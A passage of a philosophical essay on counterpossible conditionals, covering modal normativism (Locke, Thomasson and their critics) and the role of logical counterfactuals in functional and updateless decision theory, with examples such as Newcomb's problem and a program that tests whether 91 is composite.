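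Kment could ask why defining gold by its number of protons serves chemists so well. The obvious answer is that this number predicts how a sample will behave, which is a fact about atoms that both sides accept. It is unclear what a further fact about essence would add to the prediction, so the evidence for essences seems weaker than the evidence for protons.

Locke's 2020 paper also lets normativists keep talk of grounding. Necessarily, anything blue and round is coloured, but this leaves open whether it is coloured because it is blue or because it is round. Locke argues that "in virtue of" marks the difference, and so expresses finer details of semantic rules than necessity claims can. A realist will object that explanations should be about the world, and Locke has to reply, as he does about counterpossibles, that using a rule is not describing it.

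### Chess without normativism

Morales Carbonell, whose similar account does not rely on normativism, discusses another chess problem. A white bishop stands on g1 while white pawns are still on their starting squares, f2 and h2. A bishop moves diagonally and cannot jump, so it could only have reached g1 through one of those squares. Pawns never move backwards, so these two cannot have moved and returned, and no legal game leads to this position.

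How the bishop would have reached its square, if a game had led to this position, depends on how the rules are revised. If bishops could jump once over a piece of their own colour, it would have come from e3. But the revised rules could instead let pawns retreat, or let a bishop leave the board on one side and re-enter on the other. Each of these modest revisions gives the bishop a different history. Locke's principle that rules should change only as much as the antecedent demands does not determine which one to adopt. Morales Carbonell thinks the choice depends on what the people discussing the position are trying to do.

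He also discusses Peter Suber's game Nomic, in which players make moves by changing the rules. Players must consider what the current rules forbid while deciding whether to keep them. If a philosophical dispute resembles a game of Nomic, the participants can use their conceptual competence to work out what would follow from a proposed revision, but not to decide whether to adopt it. Locke can accept this for disputes he regards as metalinguistic negotiations, but it limits what he can claim for conceptual analysis.

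Chess supports Locke's mechanism more than it supports non-vacuism. The puzzle composer Sam Loyd objected to calling such positions impossible: "they are in that position; I put them there myself". Since the arrangement of pieces is metaphysically possible, a vacuist can treat these conditionals as ordinary counterfactuals about a game with slightly different rules. Morales Carbonell replies that chess itself could have had those rules, but that makes the antecedent look possible in the strictest sense, and vacuism concerns only antecedents that are impossible in that sense.

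### Which rules are semantic?

Locke's account requires distinguishing semantic rules from the other rules speakers follow. Sud argues that no available notion of a semantic rule does everything Thomasson needs.

His objection starts from her treatment of water. On her account, speakers follow a rule that if the relevant sample is H₂O, they ought to apply "water" only to H₂O. Chemists discovered that the sample is H₂O, so we can drop the "if" clause, which leaves the rule that "necessarily, water is H₂O" conveys. But speakers also follow a rule that if grass is green, they ought to apply "green" to grass. Grass is green, so the same procedure seems to yield "necessarily, grass is green", which is false.

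Thomasson replies that the rule about grass does not give the meaning of "green", since nobody could learn the word from it. For harder cases she distinguishes conditional rules from conditionalized rules. A conditional rule has an "if" in its content, such as the rule that drivers must stop if the light is red. A conditionalized rule comes into force only when some condition holds, as a bill becomes law only when passed and signed. Necessity claims express the content of rules that are in force. The rule for "looks red" is conditional, so it yields only the harmless claim that necessarily, if something produces reddish visual conditions, it looks red. The rule for "water" is conditionalized, and once chemists have discovered that water is H₂O, its content is simply to apply "water" to H₂O.

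The distinction also bears on an older objection from Quine, which Donaldson and Wang (2022) recall in *Modal Normativism and De Re Modality*. Quine argued that if necessity comes from linguistic rules, it makes no sense to say of a particular thing that it necessarily has some property. On this argument, even if "Porcupettes are porcupines" is a necessary truth, we can't conclude of any particular baby porcupine that it is necessarily a porcupine. Thomasson credits Donaldson and Wang with a clear way to separate a rule's condition from its content, which she uses to explain why Kamala Harris is necessarily a person.

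Thomasson suggests a test for telling the two kinds of rule apart. When the condition in a conditional rule fails, speakers just do not apply the rule to that case. When the condition for a conditionalized rule fails, they are confused and have to decide what to do with the word.

This test does not handle one of Sud's examples. He imagines a second name for Kamala Harris, "Shamala", which by rule must refer to a sibling. If she turned out to be an only child, speakers would not know what to do with the name. By the test, the rule is therefore conditionalized, and it follows that she is necessarily a sibling. But her parents could have stopped at one child. Thomasson separately answers that "sibling" borrows its standards for being the same individual from "person". If someone introduced a sibling-word with standards of its own, a name governed by it would not refer to Kamala Harris, much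 as "Goliath" does not refer to the statue's clay. This answer is consistent, but it relies on standards of sameness to settle what the test was supposed to settle.

Sud also suspects that Thomasson's rule for "necessarily" is circular. The rule allows anyone who has "necessarily p" as a premise to use p under any subjunctive supposition, meaning any supposition about how things might have gone. Sud objects that supposing in this way already involves thinking about possibility. Thomasson answers that children learn to suppose things from stories, and students from mathematics lessons, without first needing modal vocabulary.

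Counterpossibles make the circularity harder to avoid. Kment pointed out that Thomasson's rule seems to make "if whales were fish, they would be mammals" true, because it lets us keep "whales are mammals" when we suppose that whales are fish. Thomasson replies that whales being fish is not a way the world might have been, and uses Locke's account for such cases. Speakers then have to separate possible suppositions from impossible ones before they can apply the rule for "necessarily". The normativist can say that a supposition is impossible when it conflicts with a semantic rule, a test that requires no prior grasp of modal words, but this answer depends on having a sound notion of a semantic rule.

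Thomasson's summary of Locke describes a situation where "whale" refers to a kind of fish. This is misleading if taken literally, because the changed rules, as with Goliath, are those the speaker follows, not those of people in the imagined situation.

In *Thomasson on Modal Language*, Eklund denies that there is any significant ordinary practice of making claims of metaphysical necessity. If that is correct, Thomasson has little ordinary usage to explain. The objection has less force against Locke, because non-philosophers do use counterpossibles, and the rules he cares about are mostly rules for words like "statue" and "whale".

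### A chemist who wonders about water

Even if the rules exist, knowing them may not be enough to know what is possible. In *Semantic Rules, Modal Knowledge, and Analyticity*, Mallozzi describes a chemist, Patty, who uses the word "water" correctly, knows what water is made of and reasons carefully, but still wonders whether water could have contained carbon. According to Mallozzi, normativists must say that Patty is incompetent, ill-informed or irrational, and she is plainly none of these. To answer her question, Patty needs to know that a substance's chemical composition is essential to it, and that whatever is essential to a thing is necessary. Mallozzi doubts that rules for using words could supply either premise.

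Locke and Thomasson respond in *Modal Knowledge and Modal Methodology* (2023). According to the abstract on PhilPeople, they argue that people can acquire modal knowledge through conceptual mastery, reasoning and empirical knowledge. They do not think normativists have to appeal to essences, though normativists may. Locke's 2020 paper shows how to do so by treating claims about essence as expressions of the rules that constitute a word's use. Patty's missing premises would then express further rules.

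Mallozzi anticipates this answer and asks how Patty could derive the premises from rules she has mastered. Normativists' best reply is that mastering "water" includes knowing how words for natural kinds work in general. Thomasson also distinguishes following a rule from being able to state it. Patty might follow such a rule and still wonder about carbon, just as native speakers can be unsure how to state a rule of grammar that they never break. So her wondering does not show that the answer lies outside her competence. English may still have no such rule and leave the matter open. Kment also doubts that all the rules Thomasson needs exist.

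Mallozzi's second objection concerns claims such as "seals would still be mammals if nobody had ever spoken", which normativists want to accept. She argues that to accept them, normativists need a further rule requiring speakers to hold their actual semantic rules fixed at all possible worlds. She thinks this rule presupposes an understanding of necessity, and that normativists have not justified it.

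Locke's account suggests a justification that does not begin with possible worlds. Speakers can keep every rule that the supposition does not require them to break. Supposing that nobody ever spoke conflicts with no rule for applying "seal", so speakers keep them all and seals remain mammals. Under the same policy, speakers change a rule for "whale" when they suppose that whales are fish, because that supposition conflicts with the rule.

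Mallozzi grants that mastery of words may be enough for knowledge of conceptual necessities, such as that all vixens are female foxes. If it is enough only for these, we could use it to learn that there are no female bachelors but not that water could not have contained carbon. Locke's explanation of how we recognise counterpossibles would then no longer cover every case. His explanation of how we assess them would be less affected, since people can work out what follows from a supposition without knowing whether it is possible, as the biologists did with fractional rabbits.

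### Hilbert's Hotel

Locke leaves particular kinds of counterpossible for later work, but he sketches one mathematical example in a note. Hilbert's Hotel has a room for every whole number 1, 2, 3 and so on, all occupied. Infinitely many new guests arrive, one for each whole number. The manager moves the guest in room n to room 2n, which fills the even-numbered rooms and empties the odd-numbered ones. New guest k then takes room 2k − 1. This works because the whole numbers can be paired one to one with the even numbers, and also with the odd numbers. In standard mathematics, collections that can be paired this way are the same size.

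Now suppose that the hotel could not accommodate the new guests, and compare two consequents:

(c) There would be more whole numbers than even numbers, or more whole numbers than odd numbers.

(d) There would be more even numbers than whole numbers, or more odd numbers than whole numbers.

Locke wants the conditional with (c) to be true and the one with (d) to be false. (His note states the second consequent as the negation of (d).) The old guests need the even rooms and the new guests need the odd ones, so if the plan fails, there must be too few rooms of at least one kind, which gives (c). Locke then holds fixed that all even and odd numbers are whole numbers. For (d) to be true, a collection would have to be outnumbered by a part of itself, which would require a change in the rules beyond those the supposition already requires.

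Changing the rule for "more" is not enough to satisfy the supposition. Adopting the old principle that the whole is greater than the part, for instance, would make (c) true, but the manager could still move the guest in room n to room 2n. For the plan to fail, some number would have to lack a double, two numbers would have to share a double, or something similar would have to go wrong with the odd rooms.

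We might imagine the hotel as finite. A full hotel with 100 rooms cannot take 100 more guests, and the whole numbers up to 100 outnumber the even ones. This yields Locke's verdicts and may explain why they seem natural. But if the numbers stop at 100, every number above 50 lacks a double, and much of arithmetic fails. Locke can still say that (d) needs an additional change, but the example does not show that speakers make only small changes when they suppose that mathematics is different.

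Locke must also assume that mathematical truths are either analytic, meaning true by virtue of meaning, or a matter of convention. Otherwise, rules for words could not settle countermathematicals. He cites Jared Warren's defence of conventionalism and says that defending such a view is beyond the scope of his paper but not unrealistic. A major obstacle is Gödel's theorem that any consistent list of axioms that a computer could generate and that covers basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical sentences neither provable nor refutable. A conventionalist who thinks each of these sentences is true or false must find something other than the axioms to settle them.

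Mark Povich's *Rules to Infinity* (2024) carries out part of the project by defending the sort of view of mathematics that Locke needs. Povich argues that mathematical claims express conceptual rules, which let people move from one description of the world to another, for example from "three rows of four chairs" to "twelve chairs".

Povich also draws on Locke's treatment of counterpossibles in his work on mathematical explanation. In a standard example from Marc Lange, a mother fails to share 23 strawberries equally among three children because 23 is not divisible by 3. Povich thinks such explanations show what the outcome depends on, so he needs the conditional "if 23 had been divisible by 3, she could have succeeded" to be non-vacuously true.

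It is difficult to say which rules should change to make this true. If speakers merely let "divisible by 3" apply to 23, the mother will still have two strawberries left over. They must also keep the rule that connects divisibility with equal shares, so that "23 strawberries in three equal shares" becomes a permitted description. But seven strawberries each makes 21 and eight each makes 24, so speakers must either change the rules for counting as well or leave open how many each child gets. Treating mathematics as a system of rules does not by itself determine which they should do. The same choice arises for other countermathematicals with physical consequences, including conditionals about what an agent would do if its own algorithm had a different output.

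## Logical counterfactuals in functional and updateless decision theory

Some decision theorists want agents to consider logical counterfactuals before they act. These are counterpossible conditionals about what would follow if a fixed computation had a different output. Locke does not discuss decision theory, but if his account works for mathematics, it ought to help with computations too.

### Newcomb's problem and the rule of FDT

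The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. A transparent box, A, holds $1,000. An opaque box, B, holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take only box B or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has already put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B.

Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act by what it would cause. It recommends taking both boxes, because nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B, and box A adds $1,000 either way. However, agents who reason this way nearly always find box B empty.

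Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. The predictor is reliable because she has an accurate model of the agent, which in effect computes the same function. They compare agent and predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to a sum although neither affects the other. The agent should therefore ask what would happen if the function had one output or another, and let the prediction vary with the act. Their rule, slightly simplified in notation, is:

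FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(F = a))

P is the agent's probabilities, G is a graph of what depends on what, x is the agent's observations, and V is the value of the outcome. F is a variable in the agent's model that stands for the output of FDT on P, G and x. The operator "do", which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets F to an act a, updates the variables downstream of F in the graph, and leaves the rest unchanged. "Argmax" picks the act with the highest expected value. CDT's formula is similar but sets the variable for the physical act instead of F.

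If F is "one box", box B is full with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If F is "both boxes", box B is full with probability 0.01, and two-boxing is worth only 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so FDT takes one box.

An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT), which evaluates an act by what it is evidence for, also takes one box. EDT and FDT disagree about a case in which a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. Under EDT, the agent should not smoke, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. Under FDT, the agent should smoke, because the lesion does not compute the agent's decision function and would be there whatever the function returned. FDT therefore requires some conditionals about the function's output to be true and others to be false.

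### The impossible antecedent

A function cannot return anything other than what it returns on a given input. Suppose the agent's function returns "one box". Then "If it returned 'both boxes', box B would be empty" is a counterpossible, and so is the same conditional with "full" in place of "empty". According to vacuism, both are true, and so is "If it returned 'both boxes', the agent would receive a billion dollars". If the probability of an outcome under a supposition is the probability of the corresponding conditional, an agent who knew all this would give every outcome of taking both boxes probability 1. It could not calculate an expected value for taking both boxes, so it could not rank its options.

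Asking instead what would happen if the agent used a different function does not avoid the problem, and Yudkowsky and Soares reject this variant. The predictor has modelled the function that the agent actually uses, so for the prediction to match the act, the agent must imagine that everyone who models its actual function predicts as if that function behaved like the other one. This again requires supposing that the actual function has a different output.

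Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge "the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning" and call it FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. Soares and Levinstein (2017) also admit in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that "there is as yet no full theory of counterlogicals or functional similarity". Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. But a mathematician who explores an open conjecture does not know whether it is false. FDT also has to work for an agent who could prove what its function returns, and in that case it could not rely on the agent's uncertainty about the output.

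Updateless decision theory (UDT) faces the same problem. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai imagines an AI that has its own source code, S, and an input, X, containing its memories and sensory data. The AI asks what would happen if S returned Y rather than Z on input X. Any program that calls S or a logically equivalent subroutine on X would receive Y, and Dai treats the physical universe as one such program. The AI returns the output with the highest expected utility.

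*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes UDT as doing whatever one's earlier self would have committed to. In one of Dai's examples, a coin lands heads and an AI with $100 must decide whether to give it away. Had the coin landed tails, a predictor would have paid the AI $10,000 if it predicted that the AI would give up the $100 on heads. If the predictor is perfect, an AI that pays ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, averaging $5,050. An AI that refuses has $100 either way. An AI following UDT therefore pays, even after seeing heads.

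This calculation assumes that the prediction would change with the output of S, yet S is a fixed program with only one output on "heads". Dai leaves such questions to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", a placeholder for a solution he does not claim to have. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, ask which laws of logic an algorithm would violate if it returned something else, but are not sure the question is meaningful. Locke's account suggests that the supposition violates no law of logic but changes the rules for some of the words in it.

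### Kocurek's two readings of "my algorithm"

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek (2024) argues that FDT needs counterpossibles less often than its proponents think. If 7 wins a lottery, the winning number could have been even, since another number could have won, but 7 could not have been even. "The agent's algorithm" has two similar readings. On the *de dicto* reading, it refers, at each world, to whichever algorithm the agent uses there. The agent could have used another algorithm, so "if the agent's algorithm recommended both boxes" introduces an ordinary counterfactual. The antecedent is impossible only on the *de re* reading, where the phrase refers to the function the agent actually uses.

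Kocurek thinks the *de dicto* reading is arguably enough to give the verdicts that FDT's supporters want. If the agent had used a two-boxing algorithm, a reliable predictor would have modelled that algorithm and left box B empty. This reading also suits people, who seldom know what algorithm they use. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz had similarly proposed supposing "I am the kind of agent who chooses A".

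The reading is less helpful when no causal process links the agent to its double. Suppose two agents on opposite sides of the universe happen to run the same algorithm and face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. If one had used a different algorithm, the other would presumably still have used the old one, so an agent reasoning this way would defect. An FDT agent cooperates because it considers what would happen if their shared function had a different output. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) similarly concludes that a version of CDT that chooses decision rules can one-box using only physical causation, but that logical causation makes a difference when the agent plays against a twin.

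Kocurek identifies another case where the *de re* reading matters. Let δ be the algorithm that the agent actually uses, and δ̂ whichever algorithm it uses at a given world. Some agents may stay certain that δ̂ is δ whether they suppose that δ̂ recommends a different act or that δ does. Given modest further assumptions, the two readings then coincide, and counterpossibles become unavoidable. This might be true of a person who is convinced that they would follow FDT whatever it recommended, or of an AI that can read its own source code.

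But knowing its own code is not enough, because an AI that knows its code can still suppose that it had been running different code. The agent must hold its code fixed and suppose that the mathematical facts are different. Kocurek notes that this violates the constraint that possible worlds are always closer than impossible ones, as does the common judgment about the program that prints "Contradiction!".

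### Whether the probabilities stay coherent

Schwarz's objections apply to the *de re* reading. Mathematicians who argue by contradiction accept whatever follows from their supposition. If agents did the same, they would conclude that if FDT recommended both boxes, box B would be empty, contain a million, and contain a round square.

He also doubts that an agent's probabilities would still obey the laws of probability under such a supposition. The agent presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails that its algorithm does not have the supposed output. The agent would then be certain of some claims and also certain that one of their consequences is false, which those laws forbid.

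An agent that supposes FDT gives a different answer to one problem must also decide whether FDT still gives the same answers to all the others. If they change too, FDT could recommend an act in one situation because of the benefits of a different act in another.

William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that the laws of nature depend on mathematics. A world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 would therefore be so unlike ours that it might have no atoms, and nothing in it would be worth choosing. This is a problem for theories that rely on a nearest impossible world. On Locke's account, a speaker changes only some rules and can keep physics the same, although the case of 23 strawberries shows how hard it is to keep the change small.

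Kocurek answers the worry about probability by distinguishing the agent's words from the theorist's. Suppose an agent entertains "A and not A". Under this supposition, the agent's "not" and "and" may have unusual meanings that give the sentence probability 1. A theorist who describes the agent's state using classical "not" and "and" still assigns probability 0 to A being both true and not true. The laws of probability are stated in the theorist's language, and they hold there.

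This reply shows that the revised probabilities can be coherent, but it doesn't show which probabilities the agent should have. In Schwarz's example, some sentence of arithmetic that the agent used to accept has to become false on its new interpretation, and coherence does not determine which sentence should.

Kocurek proposes that the agent should assess these conditionals using the semantics he developed with Jerzak, which shifts the interpretation as well as the world. The proposal resembles Locke's account, which Kocurek does not cite. He concedes that there are a vast number of interpretations and that which ones are reasonable depends on context.

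### A program that asks whether 91 is composite

This example is not from Locke or the decision theorists. Picker is a program that plays Newcomb's game. It takes one box if 91 is composite and both boxes otherwise. Since 91 is 7 × 13, Picker takes one box. The predictor ran a copy of Picker in advance and put the million in box B. Now suppose that Picker ran without a fault and took both boxes. For FDT to give its usual advice, box B must be empty under this supposition.

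If rules for words settle mathematical truths, as Locke must assume, speakers could change the rule for the name "Picker" so that it applies to a program that takes both boxes. If the new rule covers only the agent's machine, the predictor's machine still runs the old program, so box B is full and the agent would get $1,001,000, as CDT says. If the new rule covers both machines, box B is empty. It is uncertain which machines the rule would cover, just as it was uncertain whether a second statue would survive along with Goliath.

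Changing the name leaves arithmetic intact, but the supposition is then about a different program that the machines could have run. This is an ordinary counterfactual, much like Kocurek's *de dicto* reading, and it doesn't answer the question of an agent that is certain it runs this very code.

Speakers could instead change the rules for "prime" so that the word applies to 91. This alone would leave the million in the box, just as calling hydrogen peroxide "water" would leave the seas as they are. Speakers also have to keep the rule that a machine running this code correctly takes both boxes if 91 is prime, and imagine a world that fits these rules. The change then carries over to the predictor's copy, because it tests the same number, and to a program the predictor wrote herself for the same test. In both cases Box B is empty, as FDT requires.

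But this change affects too much. For example, if an alarm in another building were set to ring if 91 is prime, it would ring under this supposition, although it has nothing to do with the game. An agent who disliked the noise would then count it as a reason not to take both boxes. In FDT's graph, whether 91 is prime lies upstream of Picker's output, so changing the output should not change whether 91 is prime. Speakers must also either allow a prime number to have the factors 7 and 13 or change the multiplication table, which would affect every calculation that uses it.

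A better match for FDT keeps 91 composite and changes the rule for what counts as running Picker's code correctly, so that the code takes both boxes despite the result of its test. The change affects every copy of the code, and the alarm stays silent. It doesn't affect a predictor who wrote her own program unless speakers extend it to equivalent programs, which requires a standard of equivalence.

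Locke's principle of the smallest change does not select the change that FDT needs. Changing one name on one machine looks like the smallest change, and it gives CDT's answer. Context may call for a wider change, but the agent then has to know which context is appropriate. The obvious reason to choose a wider change is that the predictor's copy should vary with the agent's program, which is what FDT needs a theory of counterpossibles to explain.

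The blog post *Contaminated Worlds Theory* describes a similar ambiguity in "6288 + 1048 is not 7336". Addition could give a different result for these two numbers alone, the plus sign could stand for another operation, or the numeral "1048" could name a different number. Likewise, if FDT recommended taking both boxes, it might be a different procedure, or the same procedure with a single exception, or "FDT" might name something else.

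### What an agent needs besides truth values

Locke's account can make "box B would be empty" true and "box B would be full" false, whereas vacuism makes both true. FDT also needs probabilities, since the predictor is right only 99 percent of the time. Kocurek's approach could supply them, because an agent can assign probabilities to pairs of worlds and interpretations. An agent that is 99 percent sure the predictor's copy ran without a fault can remain 99 percent sure of this when it changes the rules.

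It is harder to say when two processes run the same algorithm. MacAskill describes a foreign calculator that matches an ordinary one except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. The two run the same algorithm if the sign's meaning is reversed abroad, and different algorithms if the sign has its usual meaning. MacAskill thinks no further fact settles the matter, and he concludes that FDT's advice is indeterminate even when the predictor simulates the agent. The alarm raises the same difficulty, because it computes the same function as Picker if "ring" counts as another way of writing "both boxes".

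A normativist may be content to let a convention decide what counts as the same algorithm. But the agent's choice of convention does not affect whether there is money in the box, and an agent that adopts the wrong convention will end up with less money than it could have had. FDT therefore needs a reason to prefer one convention to another, and rules for the word "algorithm" do not obviously provide one.

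The agent also needs a procedure it can carry out. Pearl's methods infer a graph of physical causation from observation and experiment. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* says that nobody has formalised logical interventions well enough to infer a graph of logical dependence in the same way. Locke relies on competent speakers, who know how to change a rule without being able to state it. An agent with a formal decision procedure would need the rules, or at least a method for comparing changes to them.

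In forum discussions of FDT, some participants argue that a correct semantics for counterfactuals would not be enough. Agents use counterfactuals to choose between actions, so a theory of them should help agents reach good outcomes, whether or not it fits what speakers mean. Schwarz argues conversely that the long-run success of one-boxers is irrelevant to what the English sentence means. If box B is empty, the natural answer to what would happen if you took it alone is that you would get an empty box. Both points count against taking FDT's conditionals directly from Locke, since his account is about how people use words. FDT could still borrow his mechanism and choose the changes in rules by their results, but the agent's goals would then guide that choice, whereas in Locke's account linguistic competence does.

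### Defining a logical "do", or doing without one

Chris Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, treats "what if this function returned b?" as an informal version of a consistent question, namely what would happen if every process linked to the agent's decision used a similar function that does return b. For Picker, this means extending the change of name to both machines. Leong leaves open what makes the two functions similar. He also suggests that an agent who knows too much about its own decision should erase some of that information before comparing its options.

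*Operationalizing FDT* (2026) develops the idea of forgetting into a definition of a logical "do". Its main example is a hitchhiker in a desert, whom a driver will rescue only if she predicts that he will pay her once they reach town. The post values rescue at 1,000 and sets the cost of paying at 1. When the hitchhiker has to decide, he is already in town and can see that she rescued him. But the rescue depended on whether his algorithm pays, so it is downstream of his decision in the logical graph. With physical causation, an agent cannot observe the effects of a choice before making it, because they lie in the future.

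The proposed operator therefore discards all observations of downstream facts, cuts the links from upstream facts, and then conditions on the chosen output. Paying is worth 999 and refusing is worth 0, so the hitchhiker pays. In Picker's case, the operator would leave 91 composite and the alarm silent if the graph places the predictor's copy, but not the alarm, downstream of Picker's output.

To build the graph, the agent starts with an intuitive guess about which logical facts depend on which, then checks whether its probabilities show the pattern of dependence that the guess implies. Facts it already knows have probabilities near 1 and show no such pattern. For these, it must return to an earlier state of ignorance or measure how much structure the arguments for two facts share. The post defines the operation on the graph more exactly than Yudkowsky and Soares did, but its method for building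 the graph still relies on the initial guess, which the post concedes a proper formalisation would do without.

Another variant of FDT from 2026 drops logical counterfactuals. The agent first works out what CDT recommends. It then looks for processes whose outputs match its own, using ordinary evidence such as shared code or a long series of tests. If it would do better by assuming that such a process will match whatever it chooses, it acts on that assumption, weighted by the probability that the match is real. If it finds no such process, it follows CDT. MacAskill's calculators are not a problem for this variant, because outputs need only match up to relabelling. The alarm would also count as a match for Picker. However, the agent could take the alarm into account only by supposing that its choice made the alarm ring, and tests showing that two outputs always agree do not show that one would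 change if the other did.
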